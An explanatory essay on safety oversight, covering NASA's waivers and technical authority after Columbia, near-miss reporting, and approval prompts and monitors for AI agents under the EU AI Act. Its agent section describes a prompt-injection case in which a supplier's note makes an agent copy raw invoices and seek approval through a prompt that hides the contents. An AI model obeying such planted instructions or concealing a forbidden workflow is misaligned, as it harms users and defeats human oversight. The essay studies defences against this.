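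An organization can grant waivers that expire, so that someone has to decide again. Expiry alone is weak protection, though. Mulloy waived the O-ring launch constraint separately for each of six missions before Challenger, and each decision became a precedent for the next. Renewal would need to depend on something new, such as a known cause or a finished repair, and preferably on a different person's decision. The Columbia Board applied the idea to the whole fleet when it recommended that NASA recertify the shuttle, from materials up to complete systems, before flying it beyond 2010. These proposals are based on two accidents, and no controlled study has tested them.

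The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's main structural remedy was an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers to them, with no responsibility for schedule or cost. The Board expected the memory of the accident to keep everyone careful at first, but warned that "energy will inevitably dissipate over time". It therefore asked NASA to change its organization and report its progress to Congress every year.

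NASA gave this authority to its chief engineer before shuttles flew again in July 2005, and later divided it among engineering, safety and medical officials outside the programs' chain of command. This arrangement was tested in June 2006, when the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, who had questioned the case for flying in 2002, recommended against launching Discovery until engineers had redesigned more of the tank's foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the orbiter was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

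The objections reached the top of the agency before launch, unlike the Thiokol engineers' objections in 1986. But the objectors could not veto the decision of the administrator, Griffin, who was responsible for both safety and the schedule. The shuttle's safe return is poor evidence that he was right, since foam had also not destroyed a shuttle on any of the 112 flights before Columbia's last one.

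### Near-miss reports and high-reliability organizations

Reporting schemes aim to bring anomalies to people who can act on them before an accident happens. US pilots send confidential reports to NASA rather than to the FAA, which could discipline them. Pooling the reports gives analysts a much longer record than any one pilot has, which makes up for the fact that many people have never personally seen a failure. But having that record doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. In the study of 64 airlines, carriers improved after near misses only when the danger was obvious, which suggests that a scheme's staff need to describe how each event could have ended as well as how it did. The main drawback is the work of sorting the reports, since most flights involve some potentially hazardous error.

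High-reliability organizations run dangerous operations with very few serious accidents. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control are standard examples. The Columbia Board wanted NASA to copy three of their features: technical authority separate from schedule and cost, an independent safety organization, and the ability to integrate the parts of a complex system. The board thought cultural change would be even harder, and unlikely without leadership from the top.

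Critics object that the evidence for this approach is mostly descriptive. Researchers choose organizations with good records and report what they have in common. Like studying only disasters, this leaves out the comparison group. Researchers can't tell which features matter without checking whether less reliable organizations have them too. An organization may also have a good record partly through luck, or because it has more money and steadier work than NASA did. The Board's recommendations are sensible responses to faults it found at NASA, but the success of aircraft carriers is weak evidence that those recommendations would work there.

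### Better approvals for AI agents

A permission prompt normally describes only the agent's next step, which may look harmless even when the whole workflow is harmful. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, who is an approved recipient, but the request does not show what the report contains.

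They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, with 20 people to each. Every volunteer judged six harmless and six forbidden requests.

| What the prompt contained | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
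| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary of consequences did better than the log, but after adjustment the difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. In the hardest cases, which depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved seven of 30 requests with either design. Hossain and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

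The volunteers also worked in conditions that made checking easier. Half of the requests were forbidden, each volunteer judged only twelve, and they had no other task. Even with the plainest prompt, they refused 45 percent of forbidden requests, while Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, refused 13.6 percent. Programmers who see a harmful request once a month would probably refuse a smaller share than the table shows.

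Richer prompts are practical only if there are few of them. The summary took about 17 seconds longer than the short description. That adds 28 minutes a day for someone who answers 100 prompts and under 90 seconds for someone who answers five. Volunteers also rated the work considerably more demanding. A company that wants careful answers therefore has to let minor actions through or check them automatically, and save the prompts for actions that are hard to undo.

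Hossain and colleagues also tested an automated monitor that traced where each file's contents had come from. It detected 89.2 percent of 120 forbidden actions. When it could block actions by itself, the success rate of attacks against one agent fell from 43.3 to 5.0 percent, with a small loss of legitimate work. The same monitor has to supply the summaries that people read, so they never see a violation it misses, however carefully they read.

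Other measures for AI agents are still proposals. Passi and Singh, who observed coding agents in a computational biology laboratory, recommend deliberate points of friction where users can inspect or redirect the work, and controls that let users restrict an agent before it starts. They also want employers to assign oversight only to people with the time, training and authority to do it. Mitchell and colleagues propose training overseers to recognize fatigue, rotating them, and giving them regular work that preserves their skills.

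One way to add friction is a prompt that requires a reason for approval. A colleague could audit the reasons later, which a click alone doesn't allow, but a tired user can type "looks fine" almost as quickly as clicking. Practice without the agent has some indirect support from the flight simulations, where people noticed more failures after ten minutes of manual work. However, those experiments measured attention over an hour and a half. It would take months or years to find out whether a programmer who works without an agent one day a week keeps skills that others lose.

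### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks barely address whether people can realistically do all this at each decision.

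The experiment by Bahner and colleagues suggests that awareness is a weak standard for oversight. All of their students knew that the aid could fail, but 80 percent of those with only that knowledge overlooked the first fault it missed. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate and does not require planted tests, though a provider could use such tests to show that its overseers notice failures.

These duties have not yet taken effect. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that came into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and law enforcement, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An agent that only helps programmers write ordinary software would usually fall into neither group.
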